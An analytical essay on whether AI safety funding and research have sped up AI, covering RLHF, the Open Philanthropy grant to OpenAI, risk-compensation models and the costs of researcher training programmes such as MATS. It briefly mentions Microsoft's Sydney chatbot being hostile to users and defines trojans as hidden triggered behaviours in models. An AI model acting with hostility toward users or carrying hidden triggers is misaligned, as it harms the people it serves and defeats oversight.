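A commenter named Oliver replied that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released.

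Oliver and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Oliver put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. They still disagreed about how much time the increase represented, because Oliver thought much of the money would go directly toward human-level AI and that the race might have much larger effects.

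| What sped AI up | Whose estimate | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |
| the release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| the release of ChatGPT | Oliver | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT | half of Oliver's estimate | 4–8 weeks |

The last row uses half because Oliver credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Even on his figures, the best-known case of alignment research speeding up AI did so by a month or two.

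Neither side had much evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that was often hostile to users. Oliver took it as a sign that companies needed RLHF, because outsiders had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Both were guessing about Microsoft's methods. Companies have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming, mostly with automatic checks instead of human ratings. The 2023 estimates by Oliver and Christiano don't cover any contribution RLHF made to this later work.

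Another commenter in the same discussion argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. This is a good answer, but it means that RLHF was worth developing early only if alignment researchers put the extra time to use.

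Christiano wrote that alignment researchers used RLHF less well than he had hoped. Most of the research that built on it didn't work well on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. He thought the best argument that the work on RLHF had little impact was that researchers could have waited for companies to develop it and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models.

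How much a lost week matters depends on what makes safety research grow. If it grows in response to AI progress, faster AI also brings that growth forward, and the lost week is in effect one from 2018, when few people worked on safety. If it grows at its own pace, because researchers take years to train, the lost week comes at the end, when the field is largest. Outside funding for alignment research in 2025 was roughly $2 million to $6 million a week, so losing four to eight weeks at that rate would mean losing $8 million to $48 million of research. RLHF could easily have been worth more than that to alignment researchers, though nobody has shown that it was.

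Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, would object to RLHF even if it had not sped up AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger is the power that very capable AI gives its users, for example to design a virus. People can use the same methods to make a model obey its developer or a terrorist. His argument applies to almost all successful alignment research, so it depends on a much larger claim, that advanced AI will make mass destruction cheap and that society won't be able to stop people from using it.

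### The OpenAI grant

Christiano thought that the stronger case for harm was not RLHF but the many researchers worried about safety who had helped to train language models. Some donors had deliberately paid for closer ties between people worried about safety and AI developers. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage alignment research.

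Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work its money paid for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks.

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance the state of the art, so some of the grant almost certainly paid for capabilities work. The grant also covered most of the period when OpenAI developed RLHF. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

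The criticism began within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI's real gain was an endorsement, since a respected safety funder was now publicly supporting a company building the technology.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner soon left the board. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a conventional company with a public mission, in which the nonprofit holds a minority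 stake.

Critics conclude from this history that the influence Open Philanthropy paid for disappeared as soon as a board tried to use it. But the 2023 board faced a company with investors and a hugely popular product, so its defeat is weak evidence about what Karnofsky achieved between 2017 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who funded the grant, wrote in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda. He admitted that one board member's effect is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy's planned review of the grant has never appeared.

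Moskovitz also rightly rejected the idea that the grant helped create OpenAI, which was already more than a year old. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised outside investment and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If he is right, the grant may have slightly delayed the move to profit-making, which many critics blame for the AI race.

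A commenter replied by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each draw has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts huge investment. A grant of $30 million buys 30 draws. The grant would raise OpenAI's chance of a breakthrough from 63% to 73% if it had $100 million from other sources, but would add almost nothing if it had $1 billion. Another participant, who had served on the board of another AI lab, pointed out that the original backers had promised up to $1 billion, though that did not mean OpenAI had the money. The participant also said that investors will fund a lab on much smaller signs of progress than a breakthrough.

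On this evidence, the grant probably had little effect on how fast AI advanced. The endorsement Hoffman described may have mattered more by making OpenAI more attractive to researchers who cared about safety, but nobody has measured that either.

Economic theory also gives a reason to be wary of funding the more careful developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who choose between safety and performance. In the model, subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often make the outcome more dangerous. A very large subsidy can also help by discouraging rivals from competing, but $10 million a year was too little to discourage Google.

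### Warnings that inspired AI companies

A broader charge is that people who warned about advanced AI persuaded others to build it. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to say this about a fierce critic, but parts of it are well supported. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to leaving advanced AI to a company such as Google.

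Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, as Forbes India reported, before it was clear that such companies would make money. He has since moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

Grants for alignment research explain few of these connections. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, before the large donations began, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic rather than donating to it. The charge is mostly about the influence of ideas, which cutting today's alignment grants wouldn't undo. Critics can still reasonably ask whether a new group that promises safety will follow the same path.

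It is also hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. Christiano told Oliver he thought technology depended more on underlying conditions, and less on chance events, than Oliver believed. On that view, better chips and more data would have produced companies like these within a few years, regardless of who met whom in 2010. Christiano's defenders can add that Google researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

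Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training transformers to predict text also had nothing to do with alignment, but it is a less convincing example because OpenAI might not have existed without fears about AI. It is also unclear whether different founders would have been better. Without the warnings about AI, the leading companies might have started later but cared less about safety.

### When lower risk leads to release

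Safety research could also do harm while working as intended. Suppose a company will release a system if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or less. Its newest system carries a 3% risk, so the company holds it back. Researchers then find a method that cuts the risk to 0.9%, and the company releases it. The risk to the world from this system has risen from zero to 0.9%.

The result depends on what the company would have done without the method:

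| Without the method | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| the company never releases the system | 0% | 0.9% |
| the company releases it anyway, under pressure | 3% | 0.9% |
| a rival releases an equally risky system in its place | 3% | 0.9% |
| the company finds the same method a year later | 0.9%, a year later | 0.9% |

The table assumes that one system is released in every case except the first, and that any rival can also use the method. It ignores the system's benefits, which could justify some risk. If the only possibilities without the method are releasing a system with a 3% risk and releasing nothing, the method does harm only when the chance of no release is above 70%. Harm is more likely if the company overestimates how well the method works. If the true risk with the method is 2%, for example, the method does harm whenever the chance of no release is above one in three.

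Economists call this kind of reaction risk compensation. In a well-known 1975 paper, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, though many later studies found little or no such effect. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) gives the example of early aeroplanes. If they had stayed as dangerous as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown, so there would have been few crashes. Making them safer led to more deaths at first, and only later improvements made flying as safe as it is now.

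Trammell's model replaces the fixed threshold with a company that chooses how capable a system to release. Let C be capability, S the amount of safety work, and k how much better the company considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the company maximises:

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The company's best choice of capability is C = S − k, where S is the amount of safety work, or zero if S is smaller than k. With k at 1 and S at 2, the company chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. Doubling the safety work to 4 raises the chosen capability to 3 and lowers the chance of survival to 47%. If k were zero, the chance of survival would stay at about 37% however much safety work anyone did.

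These results depend on the company always being able to gain from more capability. If it could not use a capability above 1, doubling the safety work would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. Trammell thinks compensation is usually only partial, and he doesn't claim to know how large it is for AI.

A commenter objected that AI companies were already going almost as fast as they could, so safety research could do little to make them less cautious. Trammell largely agreed in 2024 but thought this could easily change. It has since changed somewhat, as OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety and would probably release it if a method fixed the problem.

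How companies respond to risk is still uncertain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that share the danger of a disaster. In the model, the firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, so research that lowers the risk could start a race. However, in an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race, not on the level of risk. If executives behave similarly, lowering the risk won't tempt them to go faster. But this is only weak evidence about executives, because the participants had no company to lose.

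*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face breach, describes a slower kind of compensation. Accidents make companies and governments more careful, greater care reduces accidents, and people then relax. Research that prevents small accidents could therefore leave everyone less prepared for a large one, so the post describes more warning signs as welcome. Hoping for them is dangerous, because accidents hurt people and governments may respond badly or too late. The post acknowledges that the response can be delayed and uneven.

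### Choosing research with little commercial use

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers report their work's effects on capability alongside its safety results, and avoid general gains in capability altogether. The forum post suggests that donors fund ambitious alignment research that companies can't use yet, or ways of verifying an international treaty. Funding either would also reduce the chance of paying for something a company was about to do anyway.

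Research without commercial use can be hard to test, however. MIRI's mathematical theory did almost nothing for AI products, and its leaders eventually gave up hope that alignment research would succeed in time. A 2017 rule against improving capability would also have excluded RLHF and anything researchers later learned from its failures. Keeping useful results secret avoids some of this problem, but it prevents other researchers from checking them and companies from adopting them.

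Trammell suggests favouring research that makes systems already close to release much safer but does less for more capable ones that companies are holding back out of fear. The most capable systems would then be less safe if somebody released them anyway. He also mentions legal limits on capability and tests that show companies when they are underestimating a risk. Neither makes a dangerous system more attractive to release, though limits need political support and a test helps only if the company acts on it.

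A more general proposal is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. To apply it, a funder has to know in advance which kind of technology it is paying for. Oliver says he had argued for about two years before the exchange that RLHF was removing obstacles to selling AI, so at least one person foresaw the problem. But Christiano, who knew the method as well as anyone, had looked at the same question and expected a much smaller effect.

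## Paying to recruit and train researchers

A large part of the money goes to field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting researchers rather than funding research itself. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That sum may be around two-fifths of the $351 million that Coefficient committed to AI safety that year.

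Bergal, who works on that team, starts from what people in the field call the multiplier effect. If a researcher spends a few months persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life, the field loses a few months of research and gains a career's worth. The argument holds only if programmes can change people's careers, those people would not have joined the field anyway, and the field has a use for them.

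Holton and Yagudin (2024) explained that last condition in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Another researcher is worth more than another grant when a funder has more money than promising projects, but if good researchers are already going without funding, training more only adds to their number. They noticed that many open questions had no supported researchers working on them, which could mean a shortage of either people or money.

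Money has become much easier to find since then, which favours training. But the people in short supply are mostly not beginners. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it.

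### What the programmes offer

MATS is the best-known mentored fellowship. MATS says about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers. Fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks. Each gets a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The stipends and computing alone come to about $3.2 million for a cohort of 120. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $5.8 million for two cohorts (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*).

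The budget leaves out the mentors' time, which may matter more than the money. About 100 mentors take part in each cohort, many of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood and METR. If each gave one day a week for 12 weeks, their time would add up to about five years of one experienced researcher working full-time.

Courses reach far more people. BlueDot Impact has a team of seven and has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021. AI Safety Camp puts about 100 people a year into small, mentored research teams for a few weeks. University groups run reading groups and retreats, and often send members to the fellowships.

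Other grants pay individuals to change careers. Holton and Yagudin found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for learning new skills averaged $53,000 a year. Marius Hobbhahn used one of the fund's grants to start AI safety research while a doctoral student. He told Bergal that after getting it he had "no excuse anymore", because his worries about money and a stable career no longer seemed so important. He went on to MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

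### How many people work in the field

80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, an increase of 3000%, or about 54% a year. These figures are round, and the growth rate depends heavily on the 2017 figure. If the field had 60 people that year instead of about 30, it grew by 42% a year. The count also includes people doing policy and other work, so the number of alignment researchers is smaller.

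Nobody keeps a register of the field, so every count depends on what the person counting treats as AI safety. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now have full-time AI safety roles. Most likely, this count uses a looser definition or the field has grown well past a thousand, since otherwise almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course.

Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, roughly twice the size of the whole field a year earlier. Some people will be counted twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Even if only 1,800 are different people and a quarter of them find lasting jobs, the field will grow by about 45% in a year, close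 to its past rate, while the other three-quarters will have been trained for jobs that did not yet exist.

### Whether programmes change careers

In 2023 Coefficient surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked each to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the capacity-building team funded. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

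Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came through the programmes themselves, and that people may be more likely to name a funder's projects when the funder is asking. The survey also reached hardly anyone who had joined the same groups and then done something else, and it doesn't show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway.

The accounts Bergal collected suggest that the effect varies widely. Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Hazell thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but more slowly. Starting a ten-year career six months sooner adds a twentieth as much as recruiting someone who would not otherwise have entered the field, but either person would count once in a list of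 alumni.

Several programmes can also help recruit the same researcher. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, credits his entry into the field to a university group, a book, a workshop, a work of fan fiction, an unsuccessful job application and two stages of MATS. If every programme counted him as its own success, he would be counted several times.

### The cost of one more researcher

Holton and Yagudin tried to separate the people AI Safety Camp had brought into the field from those who were coming anyway. They looked up 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after their camp, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. The reviewers then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight.

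They also surveyed all 249 people who had attended. Only 24 replied, and four of those said the camp had been pivotal. The reviewers preferred the estimate of eight in 101 because people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it.

The cost of an additional researcher is then:

budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers × share of those who would not have done so anyway)

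The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. The table uses the midpoint, $180,000, and 100 participants.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost each | Cost each if half would have entered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone who first published after the camp | 20.8% | $8,700 | $17,300 |
| only those without earlier research experience | 7.9% | $22,700 | $45,500 |
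| only those who called the camp pivotal in the survey | 1.6% | $112,000 | $224,000 |

Halving the middle estimate may be too harsh, since the reviewers had already tried to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. But they had to judge this from people's careers, without a comparable group who had not attended the camp to check against. They also counted anyone with a single publication as a researcher and did not assess the quality of the work. The reviewers disclosed that the camp's organisers had commissioned the review and that both directors of their firm, Arb Research, had attended the camp.

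At $45,500, a new researcher costs about as much as seven months' pay for an existing one, at the $80,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund typically pays. Someone must also pay the new researcher's salary, which comes to $400,000 over five years at the same rate. A funder who expects to pay that salary will find the difference between $22,700 and $45,500 fairly unimportant, but for a funder whose recruits go on to universities or companies, training is nearly the whole cost.

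### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) tried to estimate the value of whole careers. Its unit is a year of work done today by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling models with specially designed inputs. Work on a more relevant topic counts for more, and work done later counts for less.

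The simplest version of the model has a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from two years after the programme until year 60. The programme moves that work from an irrelevant topic to a relevant one, so it gains:

10 × 0.02 × 58 years = 11.6 research years

That is 58 research years per $1 million. In the full model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, on the grounds that early work in a young field shapes everything after it. At that rate, the simple programme's 58 future research years per $1 million are worth only about 2.9 years today.

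The full model also adjusts for ability, career changes and the odds of getting into a good doctoral programme. The center compared four student programmes with two hypothetical grants to people studying trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger in an AI model.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Gained per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9M | 43 | 4.7 |
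| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| a doctoral student funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| a student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| a scientist funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

The center called its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the figures for Atlas with the people who ran it. The ranking depends on some of these guesses. The scientist's single year is worth 84 because the center assumed someone ten times as able as the average researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant. A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* ran the code, found an average ability of one and asked where the ten came from. With an ability of one, funding the scientist would add about 17 research years per $1 million,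 less than any of the student programmes except Atlas.

The center does deserve some credit for ranking MLSS, its own course, near the bottom. It had already discontinued it.

### Where MATS fellows go

MATS has trained 446 fellows, and about 80% of them now work in AI safety or security. Many of those might have done so without MATS, because it chooses applicants who are already keen and capable. It also rejects many capable people. Kidd has said that without the program, junior researchers would probably move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

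MATS could better measure its effect on participants' careers. Mentors rank the finalists and offer places to those at the top, so it could compare the last people admitted with the first people on the waiting list. Kidd has written that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

The latest detailed figures come from a survey that 123 MATS alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025. The published table covers 106 of them. Across all its cohorts, about 95% were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company. The categories overlap, perhaps because a safety job at Anthropic counts as both, so the 81% isn't the share who left safety work. It is also probably too high for alumni in general, since successful and engaged people are more likely to reply. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

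The work alumni do at those companies matters more than how many join them. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports that 78% of 72 survey respondents were doing alignment research and one (1.4%) was working on capabilities. A commenter speaking for MATS in the discussion of Bergal's post gave a less favorable figure from MATS's longer-term career data, eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. If about 357 alumni work in safety, that implies roughly 45 work in capabilities, or a tenth of everyone MATS has trained.

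### Supplying the AI companies

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that this spending had created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A critic can say that donors are paying to train staff for the companies whose products worry them.

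Defenders often point to the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. One commenter on Bergal's post imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, where a programme adds 500 people to each side. The commenter counts this as an improvement because the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But the extra 500 capabilities researchers would also bring dangerous systems closer, and the extra safety researchers might not make up for the lost time, even with a better ratio.

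The split that MATS reports is a better defence. If 1,000 trainees divided eight to one, they would increase the safety side of that imaginary world by 89% and the capabilities side by about 1%. The programme would do net harm only if one extra capabilities researcher did more damage than eight safety researchers did good. The commenter from MATS thinks one new safety researcher makes up for perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers, but nobody has measured how the two compare. Anyone who thinks that alignment research itself speeds up AI, or encourages companies to release risky systems, would also count some of the eight safety researchers as harmful.

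Kidd accepts part of that criticism. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said "all safety work is capabilities work". He trains researchers anyway because he thinks market forces will drive someone to build very capable AI, so safe systems have to be good enough to compete. He also pointed out that researchers can do excellent interpretability work on openly available models. Trainees in that subject, at least, don't need a job at a leading company.

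Companies may influence the field without hiring anyone for capabilities work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. A fellow who has a mentor at Anthropic and hopes to work there has an obvious reason to be reluctant. A training programme could reduce the problem by preparing people for jobs at universities, governments and independent testing organisations, though those employers would struggle to match the companies' pay.

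A commenter counted the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic against earlier recruitment. Bergal replied that the same efforts produced the movement concerned with catastrophic risk, and that without it the world would be facing those risks more blindly. She also thinks new programmes can speed AI up far less than the early ones did, because so many other people and so much other money are now involved. That is a good reason to judge today's programmes separately, but it doesn't settle whether the early ones did harm.

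### Who the programmes select

Recruits often come to believe in the danger through friends. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, said he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a career in AI safety without being around smart people who planned one. In Coefficient's survey, the most common influences after university groups and 80,000 Hours were effective altruism conferences and Yudkowsky's writing. Someone who found the arguments weak would probably have stopped going to these groups and conferences, and so would never have become a researcher, a mentor or a grantmaker who chooses the next recruits. Agreement within the field is therefore weaker evidence of the danger than it seems.

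Bergal says more people now discover AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism. She also wants more events like the Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI. The Tarbell Fellowship places writers in professional newsrooms, where their editors need not share the movement's views. MATS backs many research approaches, but its mentors choose their own fellows and are likely to prefer people who want to work on the mentors' existing ideas. That could reinforce the pattern Wentworth complained of, where newcomers learn to work on problems that already have results to show.

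In 2023 the press criticised donors for funding the recruitment of students at elite universities, out of concern that money and prestige could win very young people over to a speculative cause. Aric Floyd, now a video host for 80,000 Hours, gave Bergal an example of how that might work. He described the resources spent on each guest at a 2022 workshop as "kind of absurd", and took the expense as a sign that he in particular should be thinking about AI risk. He left persuaded that the danger was serious, but less convinced that theoretical alignment work was the answer.

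80,000 Hours argues that field-building mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers, and that people notice when advice doesn't suit them. It admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Results from the Center for AI Safety's model support the critics on at least one programme, the expensive fellowship for high school students, which was the worst value of the four.

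Some of the newer money goes toward reaching the general public instead. One fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced content creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. Such programmes don't depend on elite universities, but they train people to persuade rather than do research, so they don't relieve a shortage of alignment researchers.

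### What new researchers add and what they give up

The number of people who enter the field doesn't show that alignment research has advanced. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, but a citation shows only that another researcher used or mentioned the work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research that he was glad existed. He is well placed to judge, although his organisation also recruits from the programme.

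New recruits may also start too late to contribute. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who started in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research. Another participant replied that many recruits, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Unless AI progress slows, this favours programmes for people who are nearly ready to start a job over programmes for schoolchildren.

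Bergal also thinks many of the newest hires at places like Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead field-building organisations, and would do more good there than in research. The advice can't apply to everyone, because field-building has no value unless someone eventually does the research. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt agrees that field-building gets too little attention, but would have working researchers spend more of their time on it, which would keep them in research and give newcomers experienced teachers.

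Another commenter asked why people with a decade in public health or work with the homeless should switch to AI, and had met dozens who felt pressure to do so regardless of their skills or interests. Someone familiar with Kairos's work replied that AI safety needs managers and policy specialists as well as researchers, and that two doctors with public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Kairos has also worded its decision emails to nudge some applicants toward other options. Two successful doctors don't show that the average doctor should switch, and nobody has measured what the field's recruits would have achieved otherwise.

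How much charities lose when someone is recruited into alignment research depends on what that person would otherwise have donated. Neel Nanda, who went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A trader who gave $100,000 a year to GiveWell's recommended charities would save about 20 lives a year. If that trader moved into alignment research and stopped donating, about 200 fewer lives would be saved over a decade, and any training would be a further expense. Charities would lose nothing if the trader had not planned to donate.

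## Few funders, conflicts of interest and the rush of new money

Many of the groups that train and employ alignment researchers depend on a single funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders that expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that, or 54%, down from 72% in 2025. Many of these figures are guesses, but the next-largest funder expects to give only a quarter as much as Coefficient Giving.

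Few people decide where the money goes. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that there were 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers, but he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise it to between 70 and 90. If there are 60 full-time grantmakers, each will direct an average of about $31 million this year, and about 33 of them work at Coefficient, based on Bergal's figures.

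### What one large funder changes

A researcher whose idea doesn't interest Coefficient has few other places to take it. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, not applications. Longview, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation (a pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden) work in much the same way, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. Those five expect to supply 89% of the $1.85 billion. Someone with an unusual idea and no contacts therefore has to hope a grantmaker notices them, or compete for the remaining 11%.

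One funder's rejection can also give other funders good reason to be wary of a project. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers about adverse selection, meaning that the proposals still looking for money may be the ones that other funders turned down for good reasons. But Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject promising proposals because nobody had time to assess them, so a rejection there may be very weak evidence of the proposal's quality.

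Donors' preferences further limit what gets funded. Hazell says grantmakers sometimes can't fund work they think is good because a donor firmly opposes it. This was rarely a problem for him, though he knows others who had much more trouble. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, a platform for small public grants, has been collecting examples of work that Coefficient surprisingly doesn't fund. Chen adds that in some of these cases, such as METR's, the charity won't take Coefficient's money.

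Coefficient has also cut the number of people who check each grant. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Quick answers help applicants, but a mistaken judgement is more likely to get through when only two people decide, and a mistake by a funder of Coefficient's size could shape a whole area of research.

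It is harder to say how much this concentration discourages criticism, because unspoken criticism leaves no record. Hazell had to word his emails carefully because a clumsy sentence from a grantmaker can be taken more seriously than intended, and people who depend on the grants have a clear incentive to be even more careful. The director of the Center for AI Policy attacked the big funders in public, but by then most of them had turned his group down and he had little to lose.

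Much of the published advice about AI safety careers and funding also comes from groups that Coefficient funds. 80,000 Hours states in its guide to grantmaking that Coefficient is the organisation's main funder and the author's former employer. This disclosure lets readers discount the advice, but doesn't make it independent. If ten groups with the same funder agree that the field needs more grantmakers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate judgements would be.

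### Joint funds and regranting

Several newer funds give the decision to more people. They have done less to widen the range of donors.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1B | mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | its own staff |
| Astralis Foundation | $100M | more than a dozen donors | its own staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | Tallinn and Moskovitz | twelve part-time recommenders |
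| Lightcone Commons | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors | fifteen part-time evaluators |
| Manifund | $8M | many donors | individual regrantors and donors |

For years the Survival and Flourishing Fund was the main alternative to Moskovitz's money. In its 2026 main round, Jaan Tallinn is paying for $34.1 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz for $29 million, or 46%. An applicant rejected by Coefficient can now get Moskovitz's money from a different set of judges, which is an improvement. But if Moskovitz lost his fortune or his interest in AI, both funds would lose money at the same time.

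The head of the company that runs the fund wrote that sharing decisions in the same round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they had recommended never went forward. The fund now asks nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. One of them is FAR.AI, which the fund has supported and which can now advise on money for groups that may compete with it.

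In October 2026 the fund also withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment theorist John Wentworth because of public statements that it said were contrary to its values. Manifund gives no indication that his criticism of alignment research contributed to the decision. A donor can reasonably refuse to support someone whose statements it finds objectionable, but the refusal matters more to a researcher who has only a handful of donors to ask.

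Regranting disperses decisions further. A donor gives a sum to someone who knows the field, often a working researcher, and lets that person choose the grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. In 2025 Manifund's regrantors gave $2 million, about 0.5% of what Coefficient gave.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good projects that others have missed. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group that got $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged into Resolution.

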